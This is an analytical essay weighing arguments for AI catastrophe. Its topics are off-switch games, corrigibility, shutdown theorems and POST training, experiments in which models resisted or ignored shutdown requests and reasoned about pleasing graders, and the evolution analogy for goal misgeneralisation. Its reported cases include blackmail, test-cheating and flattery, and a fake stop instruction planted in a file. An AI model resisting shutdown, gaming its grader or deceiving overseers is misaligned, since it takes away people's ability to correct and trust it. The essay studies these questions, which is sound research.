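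Pressed on this, Wentworth said that he mostly objected to plans that rely mainly on one AI to save us from another. If people could see well enough inside an AI to trust it with that job, they could probably manage without it. He also qualifies his concern about leaving alignment research to AI. A client who couldn't do any of the work often can't tell whether it is good, but he describes the resulting problems as the default, not as guaranteed. That claim is sensible, and much weaker than saying that every such plan will fail.

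### Is there a reason why every fix would fail?

Showing that ten proposed fixes fail is little evidence that an eleventh would fail too. The ten might even be unusually bad, since people tend to answer the suggestions they hear most often. Someone who is nearly certain of catastrophe needs a general reason why fixes fail, including those nobody has proposed.

In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky argues that practically all the danger comes from having to succeed on the first critical try. He reasons that science normally advances by trying things and learning from what goes wrong, but a mistake with a sufficiently powerful AI would kill the people who might have learned from it. According to MIRI's page, he thinks safe superintelligence is possible. In his view, people would work it out if they had a hundred years and unlimited attempts. He also thinks we could probably build an aligned superintelligence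 in six months if we had a textbook from the future with all the simple ideas that really work.

This reason is general and anyone can understand it, but first tries sometimes succeed. Voyager 2, the first spacecraft to visit Neptune, flew past it in 1989 and sent back photographs. Its engineers had tested the parts on Earth, learned from earlier probes and sent it new software on the way. The probe therefore shows why the task is hard but gives little reason to think people would fail at it.

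To show that the problem is hopeless and not just hard, Yudkowsky needs to show that tests on weaker machines will teach us too little and that companies won't take enough care. In 2016 he wrote that nobody trying to build human-level AI was checking for faults as diligently as engineers check an ordinary bridge. The leading companies now employ people to look for faults in their own models, so someone needs to reassess whether companies take enough care, and outsiders can do some of that.

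It is harder for an outsider to assess how much the tests can teach. *AGI Ruin* argues that some problems will appear only when a machine is clever enough, such as deliberately behaving well to fool its makers. Yudkowsky suggests that if this deception is typical in how early it appears, about half of the problems will first arise after it does, but he has no data showing that it is typical. Soares similarly expects an AI's abilities to spread suddenly to new kinds of task while its good behaviour fails to spread with them. He thinks most research plans neglect this, though he names some proposals that he finds promising. This general reason is easy to state, but checking it takes technical work, because whether good behaviour carries over to new situations depends on how training works.

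### Does every technical answer have a plain version?

Yudkowsky also expects any sound technical refutation to have a plain version. He worries about people who learn a term like "reflective stability", find a mistake in an argument that uses it, and think they have disproved the danger. He compares them to inventors of perpetual motion machines, who make a design so complicated that they misunderstand at least one part. A mistake about the term doesn't affect the plain argument if that argument never needed the term.

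I think that much is right, but a simple answer can be very hard to find. In 1903 the mathematician Frank Cole showed that 2⁶⁷ − 1 is not a prime number by multiplying 193,707,721 by 761,838,257,287. Any patient schoolchild can check the multiplication, but Cole reportedly took three years of Sundays to find the two numbers.

Several answers in this debate are obvious once stated but took technical work to find. "Trade protects you only if the other side can't rob you" is common sense, yet intelligent people missed it until someone went back to the assumptions in Ricardo's model. A machine has no reason to keep its options open if it won't get to choose among them later. That is also obvious once stated, but Gallow needed a formal model of choice to show how much depended on it. The FairBot proof changed "the machine will break its promise" to "the machine will break its promise unless you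 can read its mind", which is just as plain, more accurate, and shows researchers what they would need to be able to do.

An experiment might also refute the argument. If training reliably produced machines that stayed kind in situations nothing like their training, anyone could understand the result, but nobody could have reached it by thinking hard about Arnault. So a reader's failure to find a flaw in the plain argument is only limited evidence that it has none.

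Yudkowsky hasn't always wanted plain answers. "Nearly all verbal arguments for why you'll be fine are wrong," he told Caplan in 2016, and he asked people to make such arguments precise enough to discuss mathematically. In 2024 he asked people not to be drawn into technicalities. The two requests are compatible if people who say superintelligence is safe have the burden of proof, since we ask more of an engineer who says a bridge will hold than of a passer-by who points at a crack. But an optimist who has to satisfy both requests can fail by being too vague or too complicated, and someone who doesn't already accept that burden may wonder what sort of answer would count.

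## Switching it off

The most common proposed fix, which takes no expertise to suggest, is to turn a machine off if it starts doing something terrible. When Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking warned about AI, Eric Schmidt, then Google's executive chairman, replied that people would surely notice the trouble and "go about turning these computers off". Scientific American quotes both him and the engineer Alan Winfield, who listed five things that would all have to happen before superintelligence became a problem, the last being that we "fail to pull the plug".

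The usual reply is that a machine can't do its task if it is off, so a clever enough machine will make sure that nobody turns it off. In Stuart Russell's phrase, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". Russell also compares switching off a superintelligence to beating the Go program AlphaGo, which is simple to describe (put stones on the right squares) but hard to do.

Each side is right about some machines. The philosopher Elliott Thornley, in *The Shutdown Problem*, gives the example of MuZero, a game-playing program that doesn't know anyone could shut it down and couldn't stop them if it did. Schmidt's answer is enough for a program like that. Russell's reply applies to a machine that knows about the switch, can interfere with it and is trying to finish a task. Neither Schmidt nor Russell asks whether such a machine could have a good reason to leave the switch alone.

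### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, found one. (Russell was one of the colleagues.) In their model, a robot is considering an action that would be worth some amount *U* to a person. The robot cares only about what is good for that person, but it isn't sure what *U* is. It has three options:

- act at once, without giving the person a chance to intervene
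- propose the action and wait, so that the person can either allow it or switch the robot off
- switch itself off, which is worth 0

Suppose the robot is thinking of selling your old car. It believes there is a 60 per cent chance that you would be pleased, which is worth +10, and a 40 per cent chance that you love the car, which makes the sale worth −20. Selling the car without asking is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2 on average. If the robot waits, you will allow the sale if it is good for you and switch the robot off if it isn't. Waiting is therefore worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6 on average, so the robot does best by leaving the decision to you.

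The numbers don't matter much. Acting at once is worth E[*U*], the average of *U* over everything the robot thinks possible. Waiting is worth *U* when *U* is positive and 0 when it is negative, which mathematicians write as max(*U*, 0). This is never less than *U* and never less than 0, so its average can't be less than the better of the other two options:

E[max(*U*, 0)] ≥ max(E[*U*], 0)

If the robot thinks the action might be good or bad, waiting is strictly better. This is a version of the familiar result that free, reliable information can't make your decision worse.

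The robot has a reason to wait only if it treats the person's choice to stop it as evidence that it is probably wrong. It would learn nothing about the car from being switched off by lightning, and if it thought of people's choices in the same way, it would have no reason to wait for them. The coffee argument leaves this out because it assumes that the machine already knows what it is supposed to achieve. Like the other answers that took technical work to find, this one is easy to put in plain words afterwards.

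### When waiting stops paying

People make mistakes. Suppose that you press the switch when you should have allowed the sale, or allow it when you should have pressed, with probability *e*. Waiting is then worth

0.6 × 10 × (1 − *e*) − 0.4 × 20 × *e* = 6 − 14*e*

which falls below 0 when *e* is more than 3/7, or about 43 per cent. At that point the robot does better to switch itself off, which is harmless. But if the robot is more confident that the sale is a good idea, its alternative to waiting is to go ahead without you. The table keeps the same payoffs and changes only the robot's confidence:

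| Robot's confidence that the action is good | Value of acting at once | Value of waiting if the person never errs | Error rate above which waiting stops paying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | −2 | 6 | 43% |
| 80% | 4 | 8 | 33% |
| 95% | 8.5 | 9.5 | 9.5% |
| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 | 2% |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | 0% |

A robot that is certain which action is best gains nothing by waiting for a human's judgment, and it does worse by waiting if the human can make mistakes. We would sometimes want a machine to reason like this. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues imagine a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone, and say it would be irresponsible to show the child a big red off switch. But a superintelligence might think of all of us as toddlers, and reason the same way about letting us switch it off.

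Engineers can't solve this by making the robot as unsure as possible, because a robot with no information about what you want has no basis for choosing which action to propose. In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' simulations, the robot was most valuable when its uncertainty matched the evidence it had, and extra uncertainty reduced its value more when it had more actions to choose from.

Later work has made the model more general. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) worked out what the robot would do for any beliefs it might hold and any pattern of human mistakes, and *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) allowed for people who can't rank their options. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) considered a robot that knows things the person doesn't. Even a perfectly rational person may then press the switch when it would be better not to. For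 example, you might stop a program from deleting your files because you don't know that it has made a backup. The robot may therefore have reason not to wait for your decision. A superintelligence would know many things that we don't, so this is a serious limit on the original result.

### A machine that has finished learning

Programmers also have to give the robot the right kind of uncertainty. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) describes cases in which a programmer's mistake removes the robot's incentive to obey. (CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the approach behind the off-switch game, in which a machine tries to serve a person's preferences while learning what they are.) In the car example, suppose the programmers forgot that people can be fond of old cars. The robot would be certain that selling was worth +10, and if you reached for the switch,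 it would conclude that you were making a mistake. Carey argues that obedience should depend on less than a correct description of everything people might want, perhaps on one small part of the program that engineers can check.

Yudkowsky's objection, which he calls the problem of fully updated deference, applies even if nobody forgets anything. A superintelligence could learn about us from books, recordings and our behaviour, and eventually it might know everything it could learn from our use of the switch. Asking us wouldn't resolve any remaining uncertainty, so it would act on its best guess. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues themselves mention a related problem, which is that a robot with other ways to learn what *U* is might disable the switch, find out, and only then decide whether to act.

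If the machine has learned correctly what we want, we lose little when it stops deferring, because it will do what we would have told it to do. But we need an off switch mainly in case the machine has learned the wrong thing, and it would then stop deferring just as confidently. So the off-switch game gives a machine a real reason to let us turn it off, but that reason is weakest when we most need it. To rely on it, we would have to know that the machine started with the right range of possibilities for what we want and was learning from us in the right way.

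### Corrigibility

Another approach is to look for a machine that would accept correction even if its goals were wrong. Nate Soares and colleagues at MIRI posed this problem in 2015. They called a system corrigible if it "cooperates with what its creators regard as a corrective intervention", even though rational agents have reasons to resist. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) quotes this definition and compares an incorrigible system to an employee crafty enough to stop the company from firing them.

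Soares and colleagues wanted a machine that does more than stop when told. According to *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026), they required it to let its programmers alter it or turn it off, not to manipulate or deceive them, to tend to repair broken safety measures, and to preserve the programmers' control as it changes.

One idea they examined was to reward the machine for shutting down. If it expects to score 100 by carrying on and 0 by stopping, its designers could add 100 points for stopping. It would then have no reason to resist, but also no reason to repair a broken switch, since it would expect the same score whether or not the switch worked. If the designers added 101 points, the machine would try to get someone to turn it off. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues summarise the result as showing that a machine of this kind can at best be indifferent between disabling its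 switch and turning itself off.

### Why usefulness gets in the way

Thornley asks for less than Soares and colleagues did. He wants a machine that shuts down when someone pushes a button, doesn't try to prevent or cause the button press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. He proves three theorems that suggest even this is hard.

According to the first, a machine that prefers the outcome in which the button stays unpressed will try to keep it unpressed, and one that prefers the opposite will try to get someone to press it. This holds if the machine meets six conditions, most of which sound harmless, such as thinking at least one step ahead and not having circular preferences. The most debatable condition is that the machine cares only about the results of tampering with the button, not about the tampering itself.

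A machine could escape this theorem by having no preference about the button, but the next theorem shows how rarely that would happen. For example, a machine whose job is to discover facts might have a short life or a long one, and might discover between 0 and 5 facts in either, which makes 36 ways to pair a short life with a long one. To be useful, it must prefer more facts to fewer in lives of the same length. If it is indifferent between a short life with three facts and a long life with three, it must prefer a long life with four facts to that short life, because it prefers four facts to three in a long life. It can therefore be indifferent between each short life and at most one long life. There are six short lives, so it can be indifferent about at most 6 of the 36 pairs and must have a preference about at least 30.

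The last theorem shows that the more patient a machine is, the more it will give up to avoid being shut down. Suppose a machine would rather discover 5 facts today and 10 tomorrow than 6 today and 7 tomorrow. Suppose it would also rather discover 6 today and 7 tomorrow than discover 6 today and then shut down. Then it would rather discover 5 today and 10 tomorrow than discover 6 today and then shut down, so it is willing to give up a fact today to avoid shutting down tomorrow. Patience and a preference for better results make a machine useful, but they also give it reasons to interfere with the button.

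Thorstad objects that these theorems ignore the effect of asking the machine to stop. When his dog picks up something disgusting on a walk, the dog would rather eat it, but drops it when told to. A machine might likewise prefer to keep running, but prefer to stop once asked. An urgent request to stop is also evidence that carrying on could be disastrous, which is the idea behind the off-switch game. Thorstad accepts that a machine, like his dog, won't always do what we want, but says this falls far short of showing that it would cause an existential catastrophe after an emphatic warning.

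I think this shows that the theorems can't establish danger without the further premise that the machine cares too little about what people want. But Thornley is trying to design a safeguard for that case, where one that relies on the machine already respecting our wishes would fail.

Thorstad also rejects a theorem by Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar about machines in situations that their training didn't cover. They assume that a machine is equally likely to have learned any goal that would have done perfectly in training, and they construct a situation in which avoiding shutdown would serve most of those goals. Thorstad replies that someone who has learned not to steal goats or garden snakes doesn't need a separate lesson about albino snakes. His reply raises the difficulty with counting goals again, but it doesn't settle how well a particular machine would apply what it has learned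 to new situations.

### A machine that doesn't mind when it stops

Thornley hoped his theorems would show engineers which of their conditions to break. He chose the condition that, given any two outcomes, the machine either prefers one or likes them exactly equally. People's preferences often don't meet this condition. In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025), he imagines choosing between pistachio and mint ice cream, and picking at random. The next day the shop has mint with chocolate chips, which he prefers to plain mint, but he still picks at random between that and pistachio. If he had liked pistachio and plain mint exactly equally, he would have preferred the mint with chips to pistachio.

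He proposes training machines to have preferences between lives of the same length, but none between lives of different lengths, however much better one of them is. He calls this POST, for "preferences only between same-length trajectories", where a trajectory is roughly a possible life of the machine. Together with some other conditions, POST implies that the machine will act as if it were certain it couldn't affect its chance of being shut down at any moment.

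For example, suppose a machine wants only to make paperclips, and disabling its switch would cost it the time needed to make one:

| | Clips in a short life | Clips in a long life | Chance of a short life | Average number of clips | Total that a POST machine compares |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the switch alone | 5 | 20 | 90% | 6.5 | 25 |
| Disable the switch | 4 | 19 | 10% | 17.5 | 23 |

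An ordinary maximiser compares the averages and disables the switch. A POST machine ignores the chances of a short or long life, sees that disabling the switch leaves it with one clip fewer either way, and leaves the switch alone. The proposal's main attraction is that this works even though the machine's goal is terrible. But the rule removes only one motive for disabling the switch. If disabling it gained the machine a clip in both kinds of life, perhaps because the machine could use the metal, it would do so. Thornley offers the idea as a third line of defence, in case we fail both to give machines good goals and to make them reliably averse to resisting shutdown.

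People have also worried that a machine with gaps in its preferences could lose out in a series of bad trades, and would fill the gaps to protect itself. Thornley answers that the machine could avoid the bad trades by making a plan and sticking to it. Some philosophers think sticking to a plan in this way can be irrational, but an engineer only needs it to be possible.

To train such a machine, researchers put it through the same situation many times without letting it remember its earlier choices, and reward it less when it keeps choosing to run for the same length of time. Its best policy is then to choose at random how long to run and do as well as it can in that time. Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, found that this worked for simple programs collecting coins on a small grid.

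Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, tried it on more advanced systems and tested them on unfamiliar grids. Each grid had a button that delayed shutdown. A system scored 1 for usefulness if it collected everything it could in the time it had chosen, and 1 for neutrality if it chose early and late shutdown equally often. Two kinds of game-playing system scored about 0.75 on both. They were also 11 and 18 per cent more useful by this measure than systems with ordinary training, possibly because choosing at random stopped them from learning the practice grids too closely. A language model that chose between written descriptions of actions scored 1 for usefulness and 0.96 for neutrality.

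These results show that the training can work in very simple settings. Thorstad criticises what "usefulness" leaves out. If pressing the button gave a system time to collect a thousand coins instead of one, a perfectly neutral system would still press it only half the time and get full marks. He calls the lost coins a "safety tax". Cullen and colleagues accept that the total coins collected would be closer to the usual meaning of usefulness, but a system that maximised the total would prefer the longer life, which they want to avoid. How much of this tax is acceptable depends on how likely machines are to resist being switched off without it.

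### Do today's models stop when told to?

In 2025 Palisade Research, a group that tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, gave thirteen leading models a series of maths problems. Partway through, each model was told that asking for the next problem would shut it down. Palisade counted a model as resisting if it managed to answer later problems. Thorstad reports that OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted between 88 and 95 per cent of the time.

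Clearer instructions made a large difference. When the researchers told the models to comply with a shutdown request, the rate fell to 2 per cent for o3 and 0 for GPT-5, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate was still 67 per cent when they explained that this applied even if it interrupted the task, but fell to 2 per cent when they told the model that shutting down took priority over every other instruction.

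The models may have resisted because they had a job to finish and nobody had told them that stopping mattered more, though some people saw the resistance as a sign of self-preservation. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind suspected that the instructions were still ambiguous. When they told three leading models exactly what complying would involve, the models stopped resisting. The models also stopped resisting when told that the shutdown was meant to wipe them and replace them with a more capable model. If they had been trying to preserve themselves, that explanation should have made them resist more.

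This is good evidence against a survival instinct in those models. It is less reassuring about the coffee argument, which doesn't depend on such an instinct, because the models would apparently ignore a shutdown to finish some maths problems. Thorstad adds that we can't infer from one experiment on one harmless task what a machine would do when its actions threatened a catastrophe, and that most of the thirteen models gave little cause for concern.

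Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, including Thornley, published a larger study, *ShutdownMod*, in October 2026. They took recordings of AI systems working on software and inserted a request to stop. They ran 63,000 tests on seven models, using six different requests at many points in the work, and gave the models a way to check whether a request really came from the operator. The models failed to comply in 0.8 per cent of tests on one standard set of programming tasks, 3.6 per cent on another, and 1.4 per cent on recordings of real developers' work. The highest rate for a single model was 11.7 per cent, for the openly available Qwen 3.8 27B. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol and Anthropic's Fable 5 failed to comply in at most 0.3 per cent of tests on each of the three.

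The results were much worse when the models had no means of checking. On the harder set of tasks, Qwen's rate rose to 47.5 per cent and Fable 5's rose from 0 to 23 per cent. But some of that caution was sensible, because a model that stops for anybody is easy to sabotage. When the researchers hid a fake request to stop in a file that the model had to read, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had mostly obeyed the real requests, stopped in 26 of 32 cases. Fable 5 stopped once and Qwen never did.

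Doubts about authority don't explain all the failures. On the recordings of real work, about 60 per cent of the failures came after the model had checked the request and found it genuine. Some models wrote that the task came first or that they had nearly finished. One of them, Kimi K3, treated a budget warning that included an order to stop as a reason to hurry: "I need to quickly apply the fix before running out of budget." A model's stated reason may not be its real one, but this behaviour is close to what the coffee argument predicts, though on a small scale and in a small minority of cases.

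Biyani and colleagues point out that all these goals came from the task the model was given. The tests can't show what a model would do to pursue a goal it had learned in training. They also begin only after someone has asked the model to stop, so they would not detect a model that persuaded its operators never to ask.

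## Training it to have good goals

If a superintelligence wanted what we want, nobody would need to switch it off. AI companies already train their models to be helpful and honest, so perhaps they can keep doing so as the models become more capable. The objection is that developers shape a system by reward and example, and can't look inside it afterward to check what it has learned to want.

Anyone can follow that objection, but how much it matters depends on what this kind of training does to a system. Experiments are therefore more important here than for any other proposed fix.

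### What training changes

A language model is a very long list of numbers called weights. As the model learns to predict text, a procedure called gradient descent repeatedly adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that would have improved its predictions. Later, the developers give the model tasks to do. A grader, usually another program, scores each attempt, and gradient descent makes high-scoring behaviour more likely.

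The grader scores only what the model does, so a model that answers well in order to help gets the same marks as one that answers well in order to score highly. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) mentions a program that seemed to recognise pneumonia in X-rays but had learned to recognise which hospital took them. Such a program looks reliable until someone tests it on X-rays from a new hospital.

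In 2023, the OpenAI researchers Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever wrote that their company's methods depended on people supervising the AI, and that people wouldn't be able to reliably supervise systems much smarter than themselves (quoted in MIRI's *AI Developers Have Very Limited Ability to Control AIs*). So a machine that behaves well might still have the wrong goals. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a superintelligence built with anything like current methods would almost certainly have the wrong goals.

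### Evolution and contraception

Their main evidence is human evolution. Natural selection favours whatever spreads an animal's genes, so it might have produced people who cared only about spreading their genes. In an early essay, *Thou Art Godshatter*, Yudkowsky imagined such people, who would have sex only to reproduce and would give up sweets as soon as sweets began to harm their chances of having children. Evolution instead gave us hunger, sexual desire, a liking for status and many other drives. These led our ancestors to have children, but people now satisfy the same drives by eating sweets and having sex with contraception.

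The argument from this to AI has four steps:

1. Training, like natural selection, favours whatever gets good results in the conditions where it takes place.
2. Many different drives get good results in those conditions.
3. A much more capable system will have options that didn't exist during training, as people now have contraception.
4. It will use them to satisfy the drives it really has, and the result will almost certainly be fatal for us.

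Soares said on the podcast Clearer Thinking that a taste for sugar and fat once led people to eat healthily and now leads them to eat Doritos. What people wanted had always differed slightly from what was good for them, and better technology made the difference large. He expects the helpfulness of today's models to break down in a similar way.

Yudkowsky and Soares also invent a chatbot called Mink, which a company trains to keep its users chatting. Alexander's review in Astral Codex Ten describes four versions of the story. In the simplest, which Yudkowsky and Soares say is far too simple to be realistic, Mink becomes superintelligent, puts people in cages and makes them chat with it cheerfully all day. In a slightly more complicated version, Mink prefers artificial chat partners to real ones, so it kills everyone and makes its own. In a more complicated version still, strings of nonsense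 satisfy its drive better than any conversation, much as opioids can please people more than anything they evolved to enjoy. In the last version, Mink prefers angry partners to happy ones, which nobody could have predicted, just as nobody would have predicted the peacock's tail. During its training, Mink always says that it wants good chats with people, because that keeps the company happy.

The story is useful against anyone who thinks a goal can drift only a little way, to something like "keep users chatting slightly too long". It can't show how often goals drift further, since Yudkowsky and Soares chose the endings. They write that a mature AI's preferences would be "practically impossible to predict, and vanishingly unlikely to be aligned with our own", but these are separate claims. If nobody can predict what Mink will want, it might want something harmless. Calling that very unlikely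 requires the counting argument.

### Is training like evolution?

Matthew Barnett, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, who founded the automation company Mechanize, think the comparison between evolution and AI training fails. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (2025), they point out that natural selection can change only an animal's genes, which contain far less information than its brain and nothing it learns during its life, whereas gradient descent changes every connection in the network directly. In their view, evolution is like training a program that then trains a second program. It would be no surprise if the second program turned out oddly, but that tells us little about what happens when developers train a program themselves.

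They think a better comparison is with how a person learns. If you grow up in a culture where everyone thinks lending money at interest is immoral, you will very probably come to think so too. So, at least in this case, "you do get what you train for".

*Thoughts on "AI is easy to control" by Pope & Belrose* (Byrnes, 2023) offers a good reply to this. Steven Byrnes, a safety researcher, thinks that children take on the values around them largely because evolution gave them drives to fit in, imitate people they admire and care about others. He says it would be almost as absurd for parents to take credit for this as for their children's four-chambered hearts. Byrnes guesses that the drives behind compassion would fill a few hundred lines of code, but nobody knows what those lines are. If he is right, the child in the example learns from its culture because of drives that no developer knows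 how to build into a machine.

But a language model may not need such drives built in, since it first learns to produce what people write, which includes a great deal of kindness and moral argument. Our ancestors had no concept of genetic fitness, so evolution couldn't have rewarded them for caring about it. The idea of being helpful, however, appears many thousands of times in a model's training text before anyone rewards the model for it. Kraus (2025) also points out in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* that engineers can pause training to check on a model, try out clever test cases and make changes, which no one could do with evolution.

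*Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* denies that evolution failed. Humans are probably the most successful mammals ever, although people have had something like condoms for at least 5,000 years. Yudkowsky and Soares can answer that the recent fall in birth rates is what matters, because they worry about what happens as technology improves.

Evolution shows that a process can select very strongly for one thing and still produce creatures that want another. But it is only one example, and it differs from AI training in several ways that probably help developers, so it gives little support to the claim that the same will "almost certainly" happen with AI.

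### "AI is easy to control"

The best-known statement of the opposite view is a 2023 essay, "AI is easy to control", in which Belrose and Pope put the risk of human extinction from AI at about 1 per cent. They argue that parents and teachers can influence a child's brain only from outside, with praise, punishment and good examples, yet most people turn out reasonably well. Developers, they say, can read and change every number in a model, test it in thousands of simulated situations, and wipe its memory after each one so it can't adapt to the tests.

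Their boldest claim is that if a model were secretly planning to kill you, gradient descent would make the plan less likely. They argued that the parts of the network working on the plan would not improve the model's score, so training would repurpose them for something more useful.

Critics replied that reading the numbers is not the same as understanding them. *Quick takes on “AI is easy to control”* describes a "huge gap" between the two, and says that having the numbers is a reason for hope, but that the slow pace of research undermines that hope. Byrnes says that if an aeroplane tends to pitch left in thin air, its designers can probably work out why fairly quickly, but satisfactorily explaining why a model wrote "apple" instead of "banana" might take decades. He also thinks that the most powerful future systems may go on learning while they work, as people do. A test of such a system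 would be out of date as soon as the system learned something new. Belrose denied that the argument depends on future AI resembling a language model.

Byrnes added that he would be pessimistic even if control had an easy technical solution, because somebody would fail to use it. But he conceded that many of the optimistic claims seem plausible if future AI is trained like today's models, and said the pessimistic ones seem plausible to him too.

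Developers can now see a little more of what happens inside models, and the results are awkward for both sides. Højmark and colleagues report that Anthropic's monitoring of Claude Opus 4.8 found internal signs that the model was considering its grader in about 5 per cent of the training episodes sampled, even though the task didn't mention grading and the model wrote nothing about it. In another model, Claude Fable 5, unspoken reasoning about graders increased during training. When researchers suppressed the internal activity representing the grader, the model's behaviour changed and its score fell.

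Belrose and Pope were right that developers could find and alter such things. But their argument about the secret plan covers only thoughts that don't raise the score. Thinking about the grader raised the score, so training made it more common. A plan to behave perfectly until training ended might not lower the score.

### Doing what we ask

Barnett's own argument for optimism starts with something most people have seen, which is that language models are fairly general and mostly do as we ask. Around 2015, many people expected it would be hard to build a general AI that follows human values.

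People often answered that the hard part was always supposed to be getting a machine to care about human values, not getting it to understand them. Barnett found this exasperating, because his point was that the models actually carry out our instructions as we intended, not just that they understand what we value. They let people shut them down, as they mostly did in the tests described above, and they don't pursue long-term aims of their own unless someone trains them to. He concluded only that everyone should now think alignment somewhat easier than they used to, not that it was solved.

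If you ask a model to make your mother's birthday party memorable, it doesn't suggest setting fire to the house. This counts strongly against the prediction that a machine would follow the literal wording of its instructions in harmful ways that the user never intended.

Yudkowsky and Soares answer in *Aren’t developers regularly making their AIs nice and safe and obedient?*, a page of the online supplement to their book. They say that a model that plays a grizzled sea captain doesn't become one, and that a model that acts friendly may not be kind underneath. As evidence that a model can understand that something is harmful and still do it, they point to some chatbots that have encouraged users' delusions over many hours, even though the same chatbots say, when asked, that doing so is harmful. MIRI cites an estimate by Sharma and colleagues (2026) of about 76,000 conversations a day that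 could severely distort a user's grasp of reality. Such conversations are an exception to Barnett's rule, though most conversations are nothing like them.

### Would good behaviour last?

Nick Bostrom gave a more general reply in *Superintelligence* (2014), years before chatbots like today's existed. He described a world in which AI systems became safer as they became cleverer, people who had warned of disaster looked foolish, and a promising new system passed every test, then turned on its makers. The system might have been pretending all along, but it could also have turned on them without any earlier pretence. Suppose its goal was to make its sponsor happy. While it was weak, it could do that only by being helpful. Once it was clever enough, it could do it by putting electrodes in the sponsor's brain.

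If Bostrom is right, we should see good behaviour in weak systems whether or not strong ones will be dangerous. How much it should reassure us depends on how much more likely it is if training reaches a model's real goals than if training only improves the surface. Suppose you start out thinking these two possibilities are equally likely. If good behaviour had a 95 per cent chance of appearing if training reaches real goals and a 60 per cent chance if it only improves the surface, seeing it should raise your confidence that training reaches real goals from 50 to 61 per cent. If the second chance were 90 per cent instead of 60, your confidence should rise only to 51 per cent.

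Bostrom can claim something like the 90 per cent, because he said it in advance. Barnett and colleagues complain that Yudkowsky and Soares can't, because they failed to predict how easy it would be to make models at today's level act in a friendly way, and then insisted that their theory had been compatible with it all along. On this view, suspecting every friendly model of hidden motives is like suspecting a colleague who brings in homemade cookies of trying to poison the office. The theory is "functionally unfalsifiable", on the same view, because it makes no predictions about any system we could safely test.

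They are particularly annoyed that the book relies on parables where it needs experimental evidence. The chapter on why AI would have the wrong goals has an 800-word conversation between two aliens and more than 1,400 words about Mink, but "effectively zero empirical research".

The complaint about the chapter seems fair. The cookie example is less convincing, because you already know a lot about how people behave when they could poison their colleagues without being caught. You would know less about a colleague the company had chosen from millions of candidates for seeming generous. One reader of the essay replied that an argument can be sound without an experiment, and that sceptics dismiss experiments that do produce bad behaviour as artificial.

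Still, people who reply that good behaviour won't last need to say what could count as evidence against their view. When Barnett predicted that models would become much better at acting on their own and stay about as easy to correct, a critic asked whether the two of them would predict anything different before the point of no return. The critic suspected that they wouldn't. If so, no amount of good behaviour before that point would be evidence against the claim that it won't last.

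As a test, Yudkowsky and Soares suggest watching how models behave in strange or stressful situations, where an AI that truly wants to help should act differently from one with odder drives. Their supplement lists six kinds of bad behaviour, including blackmail in staged scenarios, cheating on programming tasks, extreme flattery and a burst of antisemitism. If these behaviours support the theory, a series of ever more capable models that behaved well in such situations would have to count against it.

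Barnett and colleagues reply that everything on the list is rare and all too human, and so better evidence of "human drives" than of alien ones. That is true of flattery and antisemitism, but harder to say of another of the supplement's examples, in which models left to talk to each other drift into strange gibberish. Whether the drives are human or alien may not matter much. As another reader pointed out, humans want different things from one another, and a human who became superintelligent could be very dangerous to the rest of us.

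Barnett and colleagues have a better argument against the idea that everything depends on the first critical try. They say there is a wide range of power between a helpless AI and an all-powerful one. Microsoft, for example, would be hard to shut down but can't take over the world. If AI spends years in that range, people will be able to see problems and correct them, as OpenAI did between GPT-1 and GPT-5. The supplement answers that if you enslave young dragons, it makes little difference how slowly they grow up. Barnett and colleagues object that dragons don't exist, so nobody knows this about them.

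Correcting the behaviour you see can also leave the goal behind it unchanged, as another piece in Astral Codex Ten illustrates with a parable. A captive called Nicholas says he would like to get free. A scholar hits him with a club for thinking that way, then announces that the problem is over because Nicholas has learned not to want freedom. If training works like the club, bad behaviour will disappear from the tests whether or not the model's goals have changed. To find out whether they have, researchers need an experiment in which a model that aims to help would act differently from one that aims to please its grader.

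### Siding with the grader

Højmark and colleagues, who work at OpenAI and at Apollo Research, an organisation that studies deception by AI systems, designed such an experiment. They couldn't just tell a model that its grader and its users disagreed, because models often recognised this as a test. One wrote that it should choose the users because graders would reward that. So the researchers changed what the models believed:

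1. They wrote thousands of fake documents, such as memos, news articles and academic papers, in which the grader rewards one thing and some other authority wants the opposite.
2. They trained one copy of a model on these documents, and another copy on documents with the two preferences swapped.
3. They gave both copies the same tasks, without mentioning anyone's preferences.
4. They measured how much the copies' behaviour differed. The more it followed the grader, the more the model was seeking reward.

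The documents said only what each authority liked and never described an AI acting on those preferences, so the models had no example to imitate. The researchers checked the method on models they had deliberately trained to please the grader, the users or OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method identified the right authority each time.

They then applied it to versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of training. These versions had been trained to be more capable but had received no safety training. In one task, the model had promised to be honest and could finish only by breaking that promise. The table shows how often it did so. In each case, the documents said that OpenAI's leadership wanted the opposite of what the grader rewarded.

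| | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early version | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late version | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

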